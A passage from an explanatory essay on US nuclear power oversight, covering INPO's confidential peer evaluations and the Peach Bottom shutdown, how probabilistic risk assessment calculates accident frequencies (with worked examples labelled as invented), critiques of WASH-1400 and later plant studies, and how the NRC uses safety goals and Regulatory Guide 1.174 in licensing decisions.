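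INPO began an evaluation by sending the plant a team of its own staff and experienced people borrowed from other utilities. The team compared the plant with written performance objectives. One objective was that managers should monitor and assess the station's activities to improve every aspect of its operation. An NRC inspector would have had trouble citing a company for breaking a rule that broad, but INPO's evaluators could report, as they did at Peach Bottom in 1985, that managers were not involved enough in the daily work and should spend more time watching it.

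The team presented its findings to the chief executive at a private exit meeting, and INPO rated the plant overall on a scale whose lowest category was 5, or "marginal". A plant rated low received a follow-up visit after some months, and INPO might bring the plant's next evaluation forward.

INPO did not publish the ratings, but at their annual meeting the chief executives learned how one another's plants had scored. An executive with a bad plant had to face his or her colleagues. That plant endangered their companies, and they understood the work too well to accept excuses. A scholar whom Walker quotes calls this "management by embarrassment".

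A bad INPO evaluation also carried a financial threat, because the plants' insurer could see it even though the public could not. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited required access to INPO's evaluation reports as a condition of Philadelphia Electric's cover, and in 1984 the utility told INPO to send them.

INPO also took over much of the supervision of training. It set up the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which accredits utilities' training programmes. In 1985 the NRC chose to rely on this accreditation instead of writing a training rule. An appeals court decided in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (1990) that Congress had required binding regulations, and the NRC adopted a rule in 1993. In practice it still relies on the industry's accreditation.

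### Peach Bottom

INPO first warned Philadelphia Electric's two top executives about declining performance after an evaluation in December 1984. It reported low standards, weak accountability, and managers and supervisors who were unwilling to confront poor work. A year later, INPO put the plant in the lowest category. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low" and found the company's managers defensive at the exit meeting.

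The NRC had reached similar conclusions. In a June 1986 assessment, it criticized the company for "a focus on compliance concerns" when the company should have been acknowledging and correcting the root causes of its problems. That November, the NRC's chairman met privately with the company's chief executive to express concern. INPO's next evaluation found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

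On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had discovered this. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. They told the company's management first, and went to the NRC when nothing changed.

According to Pate's letter, the company's investigation produced allegations that nearly every control room operator at Peach Bottom had been asleep or inattentive at some point. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Some also said they had seen shift technical advisers sleeping. The Action Plan had required plants to have these advisers.

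The company submitted a recovery plan in August. Pate told a committee of its board that the plan might well persuade the NRC to let the plant restart. But he said the underlying approach to management had not changed and the improvements were unlikely to last. At a public meeting in September, NRC chairman Lando Zech blamed sloppy management. A spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' news briefs column, *The Nation* (1987), called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give. Pate reported that Philadelphia Electric's chief operating officer described the meeting as one of the necessary hurdles.

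The company also proposed much more supervision, including quality-control staff on every shift, outside experts and a manager to keep track of its commitments. Pate thought some of this was necessary but that there was too much. He believed the extra monitors would weaken the managers who were supposed to be responsible for the plant, and that the company was using what it thought the NRC wanted as "a crutch". This is a more specific version of the Kemeny Commission's complaint, because Philadelphia Electric was adding things a regulator could count while leaving the same people in charge.

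In a January 1988 letter, Pate noted that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, but apparently nobody at corporate headquarters had been held accountable. He asked that copies go to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. When Austin forwarded the letter, he wrote that top management accepted full responsibility and had already hired 29 people from outside the company. But he also wrote that the letter raised no new substantive issues. According to Walker, INPO's pressure on the board succeeded, and the company replaced its chief executive and chief operating officials. The plant stayed shut for two years.

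### Objections to peer review

The secrecy is difficult to defend to people who lived near Peach Bottom, because they had no way of knowing that the industry's own experts had put the plant in the lowest category more than a year before the NRC closed it. Defenders of confidentiality usually reply that staff admit mistakes more readily, and executives listen to harsher criticism, when what is said won't appear in a newspaper or an enforcement case. That may be true of most utilities, but at Philadelphia Electric more than two years of confidential warnings produced mainly defensiveness. The company at first refused to show INPO the records of its investigation into the sleeping operators, and gave way only after Pate insisted.

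Critics can also object that INPO will go easy on the utilities because they fund it. The Nation describes the industry as becoming better organized, more open and more professional to head off tougher government action. But self-interest can also make utilities strict with each other, because an accident at one plant hurts the others. Pate's letter was severe, blaming the company's highest executives by job title and calling the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the nation. INPO's decision to raise the plant's rating less than five months before the shutdown is harder to defend.

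INPO's dependence on the NRC is a harder criticism to answer. INPO could rate, warn and embarrass a utility, but it could not close a reactor, and its warnings had little effect until the NRC shut the plant down. A defender of INPO can reply that the shutdown alone would not have removed the executives. The NRC had power over the licence, while INPO could give the directors a detailed case that the people running the company were the problem, and the directors had a strong reason to listen once the plant was earning nothing. On this evidence, peer pressure added to the NRC's authority but could not have replaced it.

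Rees drew on well over one hundred interviews and judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. Interviews are a good way to learn what executives feared and whom they wanted to impress, but a weaker way to separate INPO's influence from the Action Plan's, because utilities were meeting hundreds of new federal requirements in the same years.

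## How probabilistic risk assessment works

To apply the backfit rule's cost test, NRC staff must estimate how likely an accident is, and they take that estimate from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) contrasts PRA with the older design-basis method, in which analysts postulate a failure and work out its consequences. In PRA, analysts start with an outcome they want to prevent, such as a damaged core, and look for the ways it could happen.

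### Event trees

Analysts first list initiating events, which are disturbances that could damage the core if nothing stopped them. Examples are a broken pipe, a fire, a loss of outside electricity, and the loss of feedwater that began the accident at Three Mile Island. The analysts then estimate how often each event happens per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

For each initiating event, analysts draw an event tree, which branches wherever a piece of equipment or a person does what is needed or fails to. Each path through the tree is a sequence of events that either leads to an accident or avoids one. A much simplified tree for Three Mile Island has three branching points: whether the relief valve closes, whether the operators notice if it doesn't, and whether they leave the emergency injection running.

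These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a plant loses feedwater once a year and the relief valve opens each time. The valve sticks open with probability 0.02. The operators fail to notice the stuck valve with probability 0.1, and if they do fail to notice it, they cut the injection with probability 0.1.

| After the loss of feedwater | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Core |
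|---|---|---|---|
| The valve closes | 1 × 0.98 | 0.98 | Undamaged |
| The valve sticks, and the operators notice and close the block valve | 1 × 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.018 | Undamaged |
| The valve sticks and the operators miss it, but they leave the injection on | 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.0018 | Undamaged |
| The valve sticks, the operators miss it, and they cut the injection | 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0002 | Damaged |

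The sequence in the third row ends without core damage because, as the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found, full injection would have prevented it even with the valve stuck open. The fourth row gives an estimate of 2 core-damage accidents in 10,000 reactor-years. American plants had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by 1979, so at that rate the expected number of such accidents by then was 0.08, and even one would have been unlikely.

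But each probability has to take account of what has already happened on that path. The last 0.1 is correct only if operators who have missed the stuck valve really do leave the injection on nine times out of ten. At Three Mile Island the rising water level in the pressurizer helped to hide the leak from the operators, and it also gave them a reason to turn down the pumps. If the same misreading causes both errors, the last factor becomes 1:

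1 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.002

That is 2 accidents in 1,000 reactor-years, or 0.8 expected accidents in 400 reactor-years, which makes the chance of at least one about 55 percent. The equipment is the same in both calculations, but the estimated accident rate rises tenfold because the analyst has recognized that two apparently separate mistakes have the same cause.

### Fault trees and common causes

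Analysts can take some branch probabilities from operating records, for example by counting how often relief valves have stuck. For branches that concern whole systems that have rarely or never failed, they build a fault tree, which works backward from the system's failure to the part failures that could cause it. They connect these part failures with "and" gates, where all the listed failures must happen together, and "or" gates, where any one is enough.

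Consider a backup feedwater system with one water tank and two lines, each with a pump and a valve. The system fails if the tank is empty or if both lines fail. A line fails if its pump doesn't start or if someone has left its valve closed. From this tree the analysts extract the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that defeat the system. There are five here:

- the empty tank
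- both pumps
- both valves
- the first pump and the second valve
- the first valve and the second pump

Suppose (again with invented figures) that a pump fails to start with probability 0.01, a valve is closed with probability 0.001 and the tank is empty with probability 0.00001. The analysts multiply the probabilities within each cut set and add up the results:

0.00001 + 0.0001 + 0.000001 + 0.00001 + 0.00001 = 0.000131

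The system would then fail about once in 7,600 demands. Adding the cut sets' probabilities double-counts the cases where two cut sets occur together, but this makes almost no difference when the probabilities are small. A system that meets the single-failure criterion has no cut set consisting of only one active component, such as a pump, but the criterion does not limit the probability of longer cut sets.

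Real plants have too many possible paths to list by hand. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) puts the number for a real system at perhaps billions or more, so analysts have to pick out the subset that matters. The two-way branches are also a simplification, since a valve can leak without being fully open or closed, and a fire can be small or large and burn for a minute or an hour.

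The calculation above assumed that the two pumps fail independently. They may well have come from the same factory, and the same technician may have serviced both from the same faulty instructions. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to include it is the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its twin. If each pump has a total failure probability of Q, then

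P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. That is almost eleven times the 0.0001 given by multiplying 0.01 by itself, and it makes the whole feedwater system more than eight times as likely to fail. In this model a third identical pump would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. A pump with a different design and power source would help more. The closed valves in both backup lines at Three Mile Island show why it is dangerous to assume that failures are independent. If each valve had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being closed, the chance of both being closed would have been one in a million, but a single test two days earlier may have left both shut.

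Analysts also include human errors in the trees. Apostolakis considers the standard handbook adequate for errors in routine work such as maintenance, but errors during an accident are harder to assess. He separates errors of omission, where the crew fails to take a prescribed step, from errors of commission, where it does something that makes matters worse. At Three Mile Island, missing the stuck valve was an omission, and cutting the injection, the decisive error, was a commission. He acknowledges that assessments do not handle either kind well, especially errors of commission.

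### Core damage, release and harm

Engineers divide a full assessment into three levels, which *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000) describes in plain terms. The paper is a critique from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety.

Level 1 ends with the core damage frequency (CDF). The analysts take every path that ends in core damage, from every initiating event, and add up the frequencies:

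CDF = Σ (frequency of the initiating event × probability of the path that follows)

A CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ means 5 accidents in 100,000 reactor-years, or one in 20,000. The total for a real plant includes thousands of paths, but a few usually account for most of it.

Level 2 starts with a damaged core and follows what happens to the containment. From it comes the large early release frequency (LERF), which counts only accidents that release a great deal of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected:

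LERF = Σ (frequency of the core-damage path × probability that it leads to a large early release)

The stuck-valve path above has a frequency of 2 in 10,000. If the containment failed early in 1 percent of those accidents, the path would add 2 in a million to the LERF. Level 3 estimates the radiation doses to the public, deaths and environmental damage that a release would cause, taking into account the weather and where people live.

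Most plant owners had submitted only Level 1 and Level 2 studies when Lochbaum wrote. He argued that these were not risk assessments, since risk depends on consequences as well as probability. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, replied in an October 2000 letter, *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*, that Level 3 results vary greatly from site to site and are very uncertain. Core damage has to happen before the reactor can cause serious harm, so reducing it is sensible, and LERF has a well-understood relationship to early deaths. This is a good defence of using the two measures to compare changes to a plant, but they describe the danger less well, because an accident that contaminates land for decades without killing anyone quickly may not count towards LERF. The committee itself hoped that every plant would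 eventually have a complete Level 3 study.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff put the chance of a major core-damage accident at about 1 in 100 million per reactor-year. The agency then commissioned a proper calculation from a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the team's work in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its report number.

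Rasmussen's team estimated a core damage frequency of roughly one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 reactor-years, at least a thousand times higher than the 1971 figure. According to Apostolakis, this was much higher than nuclear experts had expected, but the team also showed that core damage would not always be catastrophic for the public. It found that radioactivity could bypass the containment building by a route that traditional analysis had missed, and it quantified how much human errors and failures with a common cause mattered. The largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in pressurized water reactors was a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. Lewis and colleagues reported that the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978.

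The study was controversial from the start, and in July 1977 the NRC set up a seven-member group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had not been involved. In September 1978 they concluded that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more widely. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty.

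The reviewers found that the team had too little data on many components, had sometimes used wrong statistical methods and had treated common-cause failures inadequately, which could make the estimate too low. The team had also given no credit for people's ability to improvise, as the staff did during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and this could make the estimate too high. The reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed. They also found the report so hard to follow that outside experts could not check it properly.

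They most harshly criticized the executive summary, which the public and policymakers read. It did not show the full consequences of an accident or emphasize the uncertainty enough, and people had misused it in arguments over whether reactors were acceptably safe. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

Lewis and colleagues wanted the NRC to rely on the method to rank accidents, but not to estimate absolute probabilities unless it had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainty. The NRC was neglecting the ranking. The reviewers pointed out that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors were important contributors to the risk in WASH-1400, but had too low a priority in the agency's research and regulation. Six months later, all three combined at Three Mile Island. Lochbaum quotes an NRC official, Robert Bernero, who said in 1983 that the nuclear community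 had been preoccupied with using the method to set safety goals, at the expense of applications that had anticipated this type of accident.

The Kemeny Commission made the same complaint in finding A.16. The study had shown that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe break that licensing focused on, and could have the same consequences. The Commission added that reactors had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation, and that "such an accident should have been expected during that period."

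This finding makes more sense if the expected accident was a small leak of this size, without the core damage that the operators' response then caused. A core damage frequency of one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 per reactor-year implies only 0.004 to 0.04 damaged cores in 400 reactor-years, so WASH-1400 gave no reason to expect a meltdown by 1979. The stuck-valve example shows how much an estimate can depend on whether the analyst treats the operators' mistakes as independent.

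### Later studies

NUREG-1150, the NRC's next major study, covered five plants and was published in draft in February 1987. It addressed the main criticism from the Lewis review by examining in detail how uncertain its results were. It also calculated the consequences of accidents. These were highly uncertain and depended heavily on the site, so a result for one plant was a poor guide to the danger at another.

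In 1988 the NRC asked every plant owner to look for weaknesses in its plant that could lead to a severe accident. All of them chose to use a PRA. The resulting studies, called individual plant examinations, produced a risk estimate for each plant, but the NRC had not set a standard for doing them. When the agency compared the studies, it found that owners had defined core damage in substantially different ways. Some used the water level in the reactor vessel, and others used the temperature or oxidation of the fuel cladding. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that some owners had also made very optimistic assumptions about human error, which NRC reviewers caught.

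Lochbaum found stranger differences between plants of the same design. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas were built from the same blueprints. At Callaway, the most likely route to core damage was a pipe break that flooded an electrical equipment room, Room 3101. Wolf Creek has the same room, but its owner calculated that a flood there was only a tenth as likely to damage the core. The two plants' estimates for a small pipe break differed by a factor of twenty. Watts Bar in Tennessee was at first calculated to be 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, its sister plant under the same owner. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two.

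The advisory committee replied that sister plants are seldom identical. St. Lucie's two reactors in Florida, for example, have different fuel assemblies and numbers of control rods, and plants can also differ in their procedures, management and control rooms. These differences may explain some of the gaps, but St. Lucie is weak evidence about two plants built from one set of drawings, and the Watts Bar ratio shrank when people redid the arithmetic. The committee conceded that the results also depend on the analysts and their methods. It expected a common standard, which engineering societies were then writing, to reduce the problem.

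The differences cast doubt on the claim that PRA ranks risks reliably even where its absolute numbers are poor. Flooding in Room 3101 came first on Callaway's list. If Wolf Creek's lower figure reflected its analysts' assumptions rather than its equipment, one of the two owners may have been spending money on the wrong problem.

However, Lochbaum himself quotes a 1984 NRC document reporting that almost every plant-specific PRA had revealed deficiencies in design or operation. The advisory committee credited PRA with the requirement that backup feedwater start automatically, and partly with the rules on total loss of AC power at a plant and on failure of the control rods to shut the reactor down. A PRA can be useful for finding such faults even if its final number is wrong by a factor of ten.

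### What the calculations leave out

No analyst can prove that a list of accidents is complete. Lewis and colleagues called completeness conceptually impossible, and thought the most anyone could show was that the missing accidents contributed little to the risk. By 2000 the advisory committee believed that the studies were unlikely to have missed any major contributor, because so many different people had done them. That belief is reasonable for accidents that many teams have looked for, but less so for accidents outside the studies' usual scope. The committee acknowledged that assessments often covered only plants at full power, and that they treated fires and accidents during shutdown less completely. Most assessments left out the pools that store used fuel, where researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that an accident could kill tens of thousands of people.

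Lochbaum's main complaint was that PRAs assume plants operate within their licence conditions and have adequate designs. Yet owners reported 1,473 violations to the NRC in 1997, and 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994, nearly one a day. When the NRC's chairman asked in 1999 how PRAs dealt with design failures, the agency's head of research, Ashok Thadani, agreed that they didn't. He said a design error was a blunder and "not the sort of thing you can deal with in a probabilistic manner."

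The advisory committee called it very misleading to count violations without judging how much each one mattered. It cited an NRC study of violations of plants' design bases, which found that about 8 percent had some safety significance in 1990 and about 1 percent in 1998. This finding counters the suggestion that every violation undermines the estimate. But the study counted a violation as significant if it could change the core damage frequency, so it relied on the kind of calculation Lochbaum was questioning. Such a study also can't include design errors that no one has found yet.

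A dispute over the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania illustrates the problem. After engineers raised concerns about its spent fuel pool, the NRC commissioned a risk analysis. The analysts assumed that workers would begin restoring cooling as soon as the water reached 125 degrees Fahrenheit. When the engineers objected, the NRC answered that the licence required the pool to stay below 125 degrees and that the workers were trained to comply. The engineers pointed out that the plant had no temperature instruments for the workers to use. According to Lochbaum, the NRC still kept the assumption, which lowered the calculated probability at least tenfold. The agency was treating a requirement as evidence of what people would do, much as the Kemeny Commission had described fifteen years earlier.

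Human error raises a wider version of this doubt. Researchers at the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory examined 20 recent incidents at nuclear plants. They reported in 2000 that human performance accounted for 5 to 8 percent of the risk in existing PRAs, but for over 90 percent, on average, of the importance of the incidents. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the PRAs covered all the accidents an analyst could imagine, while the study covered only incidents that had happened. Still, the researchers found that the PRAs omitted most of the human factors that had mattered, including mistakes that go unnoticed until something else fails. The advisory committee agreed that human error was one of the larger uncertainties, but it denied that analysts ignored serious mistakes and noted that many experts thought PRAs gave operators too little credit.

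Neither side had a way to include the attitudes that the Kemeny Commission thought most important. Apostolakis writes that risk assessments do not include safety culture's influence on how crews behave, and may never do so, because nobody has found indicators that predict that influence. NUREG-1150 covered five plants, including Peach Bottom. Its draft appeared the month before the NRC closed Peach Bottom because operators had been sleeping on shift.

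### Checking the estimates against experience

The obvious way to test the WASH-1400 estimate is to count accidents. Since 1979, five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage: Three Mile Island Unit 2 that year, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The world's plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the rate is about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is two and a half times the upper end of the WASH-1400 range and 25 times the lower end.

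The comparison is rough because Chernobyl's reactor was of a Soviet design that WASH-1400 did not cover, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. American plants alone have had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. If the true frequency were one in 20,000 reactor-years, there would be a 22 percent chance of at least one accident in that time. With only one event, the usual 90 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 100,000 reactor-years to one in 1,000. The American record is enough to discredit the 1971 estimate of one in 100 million, but not to choose between most of the later estimates. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, had anticipated this difficulty. He doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

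Early risk estimates for the same event could also differ widely. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a later blog post with the same main title as Lochbaum's report, the Union of Concerned Scientists compared two calculations of the risk from the Browns Ferry fire. The industry's figure was less than 1 percent of the NRC's. The group attributed the gap to immature models and a lack of data, and accepted that the models and data had since improved a great deal.

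Apostolakis, a professor at MIT, offers the fullest defence of the method. He sat on the advisory committee that answered Lochbaum and took part in its debates on these questions, so the two replies are not independent. He argues that the uncertainties exist whether or not anyone calculates them, and that decisions are better when experts have set them out and others have reviewed them. Experienced analysts care more about the leading accident paths than about the total, and become suspicious when the total is very low. He says that no responsible body decides on the number alone.

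His best example comes from the space shuttle. Engineers using a traditional method had identified 313 ways the shuttle's auxiliary power units could fail and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. A risk assessment showed that 20 failure paths accounted for 99 percent of the chance of losing the crew or vehicle from a failure of these units. Two of the 20 were not on the critical list. The result helped engineers decide where to look, and it would still be useful even if the overall probability were somewhat wrong.

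Apostolakis is less persuasive on the shuttle's overall risk. An early assessment estimated, with 90 percent confidence, that the chance of losing the vehicle was between one in 230 and one in 76 per flight. By 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or one in 57. Apostolakis calls the estimate the right order of magnitude. That is fair, because two losses in 113 flights would not be surprising if the true risk were one in 76. But the observed rate was worse than the pessimistic end of the range, and two losses are too few to show that the range was right.

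Much of his case depends on peer review to separate good assessments from bad ones. Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, and his co-authors later replied that telling the two apart "is itself a black art". The history of WASH-1400 partly supports them, because its reviewers found the report too obscure and the original peer review inadequate. Quality standards have since made assessments more uniform, but two teams that follow the same standard can still overlook the same risks.

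The dispute matters more when a regulator uses PRA to remove requirements. Apostolakis describes a pattern in which an industry's engineers first distrust the method, then act on the dangers it reveals, and only later accept its evidence that some existing requirements add little to safety. A mistaken estimate at the second stage usually wastes money on an unnecessary precaution, but at the third stage it can lead the regulator to drop a necessary one. When Lochbaum wrote, the NRC had begun to let owners cut back tests and inspections based on these calculations, and he wanted the agency to stop until the faults were corrected. The advisory committee thought stopping would be a disservice to the nation, because the assessments were still the best available picture of the risk. But it agreed with him that the public could not properly judge such decisions without access to the up-to-date assessments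 behind them.

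## How the NRC turned risk estimates into licensing decisions

A calculated accident frequency helps a regulator only after the regulator has decided what frequency to accept. The Kemeny Commission had chosen not to examine how safe is "safe enough", and Pigford had put the lack of quantified safety goals first among the NRC's problems. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a staff paper for the commissioners, says the NRC began work on such goals because of the Kemeny Commission's recommendations. The commissioners issued a first version in 1983 and the final policy statement in August 1986.

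### The safety goals

The policy statement first gives its goals in words. People near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. NRC then set two numerical objectives for judging whether plants meet these goals:

- The average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents.
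- People in the surrounding area should face a risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation of no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

The NRC counts people within a mile of the site boundary for prompt deaths and within 10 miles for cancer. In the 1980s, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, and cancer about 2 in 1,000. The objectives allow 0.1 percent of those rates, or a yearly risk of about 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer. Many industry commenters had wanted 1 percent.

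Checking a plant directly against these limits takes a Level 3 assessment, which few owners had done. NRC staff therefore use two quantities that most assessments already produce. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) uses core damage frequency (CDF) as a proxy for the cancer risk and large early release frequency (LERF) as a proxy for the risk of prompt death. The benchmarks per reactor-year are a CDF of 1 in 10,000 and a LERF of 1 in 100,000.

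Suppose that a large early release would give someone living within a mile a 3 percent chance of prompt death, and that a core-damage accident would give someone within 10 miles a 0.4 percent chance of fatal cancer. For a plant exactly at the benchmarks, the yearly risks are

prompt death: 1/100,000 × 0.03 = 3 in 10 million

fatal cancer: 1/10,000 × 0.004 = 4 in 10 million

Both are within the limits. On these assumptions, a plant could suffer core damage once every 2,000 years and still meet the cancer objective. A country with 100 such reactors would average one meltdown every 20 years. At the CDF benchmark, it would average one a century.

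The health objectives alone would therefore permit accidents like Three Mile Island, which destroyed a reactor without detectable health effects. NRC (2000) describes a staff proposal to make preventing core damage a "goal" rather than an "objective", because the existing goals covered only risks to life and health. The 2018 guide still relies on the 1986 statement and derives its benchmark for core damage frequency (CDF) from the health objectives.

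The two limits also apply to an individual's risk, so a plant beside a city can meet them as well as one in a desert. Lochbaum quotes Stephen Hanauer of the NRC, who wrote in 1975 that people find a catastrophe that kills 1,000 at once far more threatening than 1,000 fatal car crashes. The goal for society covers this concern but has no numerical limit of its own.

The policy statement is not a regulation, so an inspector cannot cite a plant for missing the goals. The goals mainly affect decisions through the guidelines NRC staff follow when analysing a proposed backfit or a licensee's request to change its requirements.

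### Why the NRC chose "risk-informed"

In August 1995 the NRC's commissioners adopted a policy statement on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They wanted staff to use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to help remove unnecessary conservatism from the agency's requirements and, where appropriate, justify new requirements under the backfit rule. Analysts were to make their estimates as realistic as practicable, and the supporting data were to be public. Licensees still had to follow existing rules until the NRC changed them. The commissioners expected better safety decisions above all, but also more efficient use of NRC staff and less unnecessary burden on licensees.

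The policy statement said PRA should complement the deterministic approach and support defense in depth. The commissioners' 1999 white paper called this position "risk-informed", as opposed to "risk-based". The main argument for it is that a PRA includes only the accidents someone has thought of. The 2018 guide describes defense in depth as a way to account for failures that neither the PRA nor traditional engineering analysis has foreseen. The guide also acknowledges, as Apostolakis did, that analysts cannot yet explicitly assess how an organization's performance affects risk.

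The guide describes a more permissive system that the NRC could have adopted, in which licensees could drop any measure that was unnecessary for adequate protection if it did little to reduce risk or if its benefits did not justify its cost. The NRC instead decided to permit only small increases in risk, because the estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept appearing even in a mature industry. This allowance for errors in the assessments answers part of Lochbaum's criticism. It is harder to establish whether the allowance is large enough, because nobody knows the size of the errors.

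### Regulatory Guide 1.174

NRC turned the policy into a procedure in July 1998 with Regulatory Guide 1.174, whose third revision is the 2018 guide. It covers requests to change a plant's licensing basis, which includes the regulations, licence conditions and commitments that apply to it. A licensee might want to test a valve less often, for example, or to keep a pump out of service for longer. The guide describes one acceptable way to justify such a change, and licensees may propose others. It has five principles:

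1. The change meets current regulations, unless the licensee is also asking for an exemption.
2. The change is consistent with defense in depth.
3. The plant keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the safety goals.
5. The licensee monitors the effects of the change.

The fourth principle has numerical guidelines, which sort requests by the increase in CDF and LERF per reactor-year.

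| Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total CDF or LERF |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if the totals are reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 for CDF and 1 in 100,000 for LERF |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

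A request has to meet the guidelines for both measures. If there are signs that the plant's total risk is well above the benchmarks, the focus should shift to reducing that risk, even when the increase is very small.

The guide calls the boundaries "not definitive", and NRC reviewers give more scrutiny to requests near them. A licensee may argue that a result just over a boundary belongs on the other side, perhaps because the analysts made pessimistic assumptions about fires. The licensee also has to show that the result would not change significantly under other reasonable assumptions. The guide describes comparing results with the guidelines as somewhat subjective.

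### A longer outage for a diesel generator

Consider a plant with two emergency diesel generators, either of which can power the safety equipment when the grid fails. The licence allows one diesel to be out of service for three days before the reactor has to shut down. The owner asks for 14 days, so that mechanics can overhaul a diesel while the plant is running. The owner expects this to make one diesel unavailable for an extra 0.5 percent of the year, or about 44 hours. (The plant and its figures are invented.)

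During those hours, the core will be damaged if the plant loses outside power, the other diesel fails and nobody restores power in time. The plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year, the other diesel fails with probability 0.05, and the crew fails to restore power with probability 0.1. The increase in CDF is

0.03 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00000075

or 7.5 in 10 million per reactor-year. If one in ten of these accidents leads to a large early release, LERF rises by 7.5 in 100 million. Both increases are below the lowest boundaries, so the owner does not have to calculate the plant's total risk.

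The calculation assumes that one diesel's condition is unrelated to the other's. That is reasonable when mechanics remove a healthy diesel for a planned overhaul. But if the diesel is out because it broke down, its twin may have the same defect. In the beta-factor model, a β of only 0.05 raises the chance that the twin also fails from 0.05 to about 0.095. If the analysts round this to 0.1 and apply it to all the extra outage time, the increase in CDF doubles to 1.5 in a million and the increase in LERF to 1.5 in 10 million. Both results fall in the middle region, so the owner has to show that the plant's total risk is below the benchmarks. To do so, it has to account for fires, earthquakes and accidents during shutdown, at least well enough to show that they would not change the decision.

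The owner could also make ten changes of this size over the years. Each increase of 7.5 in 10 million is in the lowest region, but together they come to 7.5 in a million. With the doubled figure, the ten changes add 1.5 in 100,000, which is more than the NRC would normally consider in a single request and a 30 percent increase for a plant that started with a CDF of 5 in 100,000. Adding the increases may also understate the total. If one change lets a diesel generator stay out of service longer and another does the same for the backup batteries, both may be unavailable when the grid fails.

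Under the guide, the NRC should track the cumulative effect of such changes in its decisions, and the PRA should reflect earlier changes. When a result approaches a boundary, the licensee should also report the trend in CDF and LERF. These precautions rely on an up-to-date PRA that includes all relevant dependencies. They are weakest for a series of very small changes, because the guide does not require the total CDF for any one of them.

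The owner also has to satisfy the other principles. With one diesel out of service, one more failure would leave the plant without emergency power, which the single-failure criterion is meant to prevent. Licences already allow a diesel to be out of service for short periods, but the owner has to justify extending the period. NRC reviewers would ask whether enough redundancy remained and whether the owner was relying too heavily on procedures instead of equipment. The owner could strengthen its case by bringing in a temporary generator. The owner would also need a programme for checking what else was out of service before each overhaul, and would have to monitor afterwards whether the diesels were as reliable as the calculation assumed.

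### Four categories of equipment

Regulatory Guide 1.174 is mainly for individual requests. Section 50.69 of the NRC's rules, usually called 10 CFR 50.69 and adopted in 2004, lets a licensee reclassify equipment across the plant. It directly addresses the Kemeny Commission's complaint that the NRC put every component on one side or the other of the "safety-related" line. The rule keeps the old label and also asks how much the component matters to the plant's safety. The result is four risk-informed safety classes (RISC):

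| | Safety-significant | Low safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related** | RISC-1: the existing strict requirements stay | RISC-3: many special requirements no longer apply, but the licensee must have reasonable confidence that the equipment will work in a design-basis accident |
| **Not safety-related** | RISC-2: the licensee must ensure that the equipment performs as the risk assessment assumes | RISC-4: ordinary industrial practice is enough |

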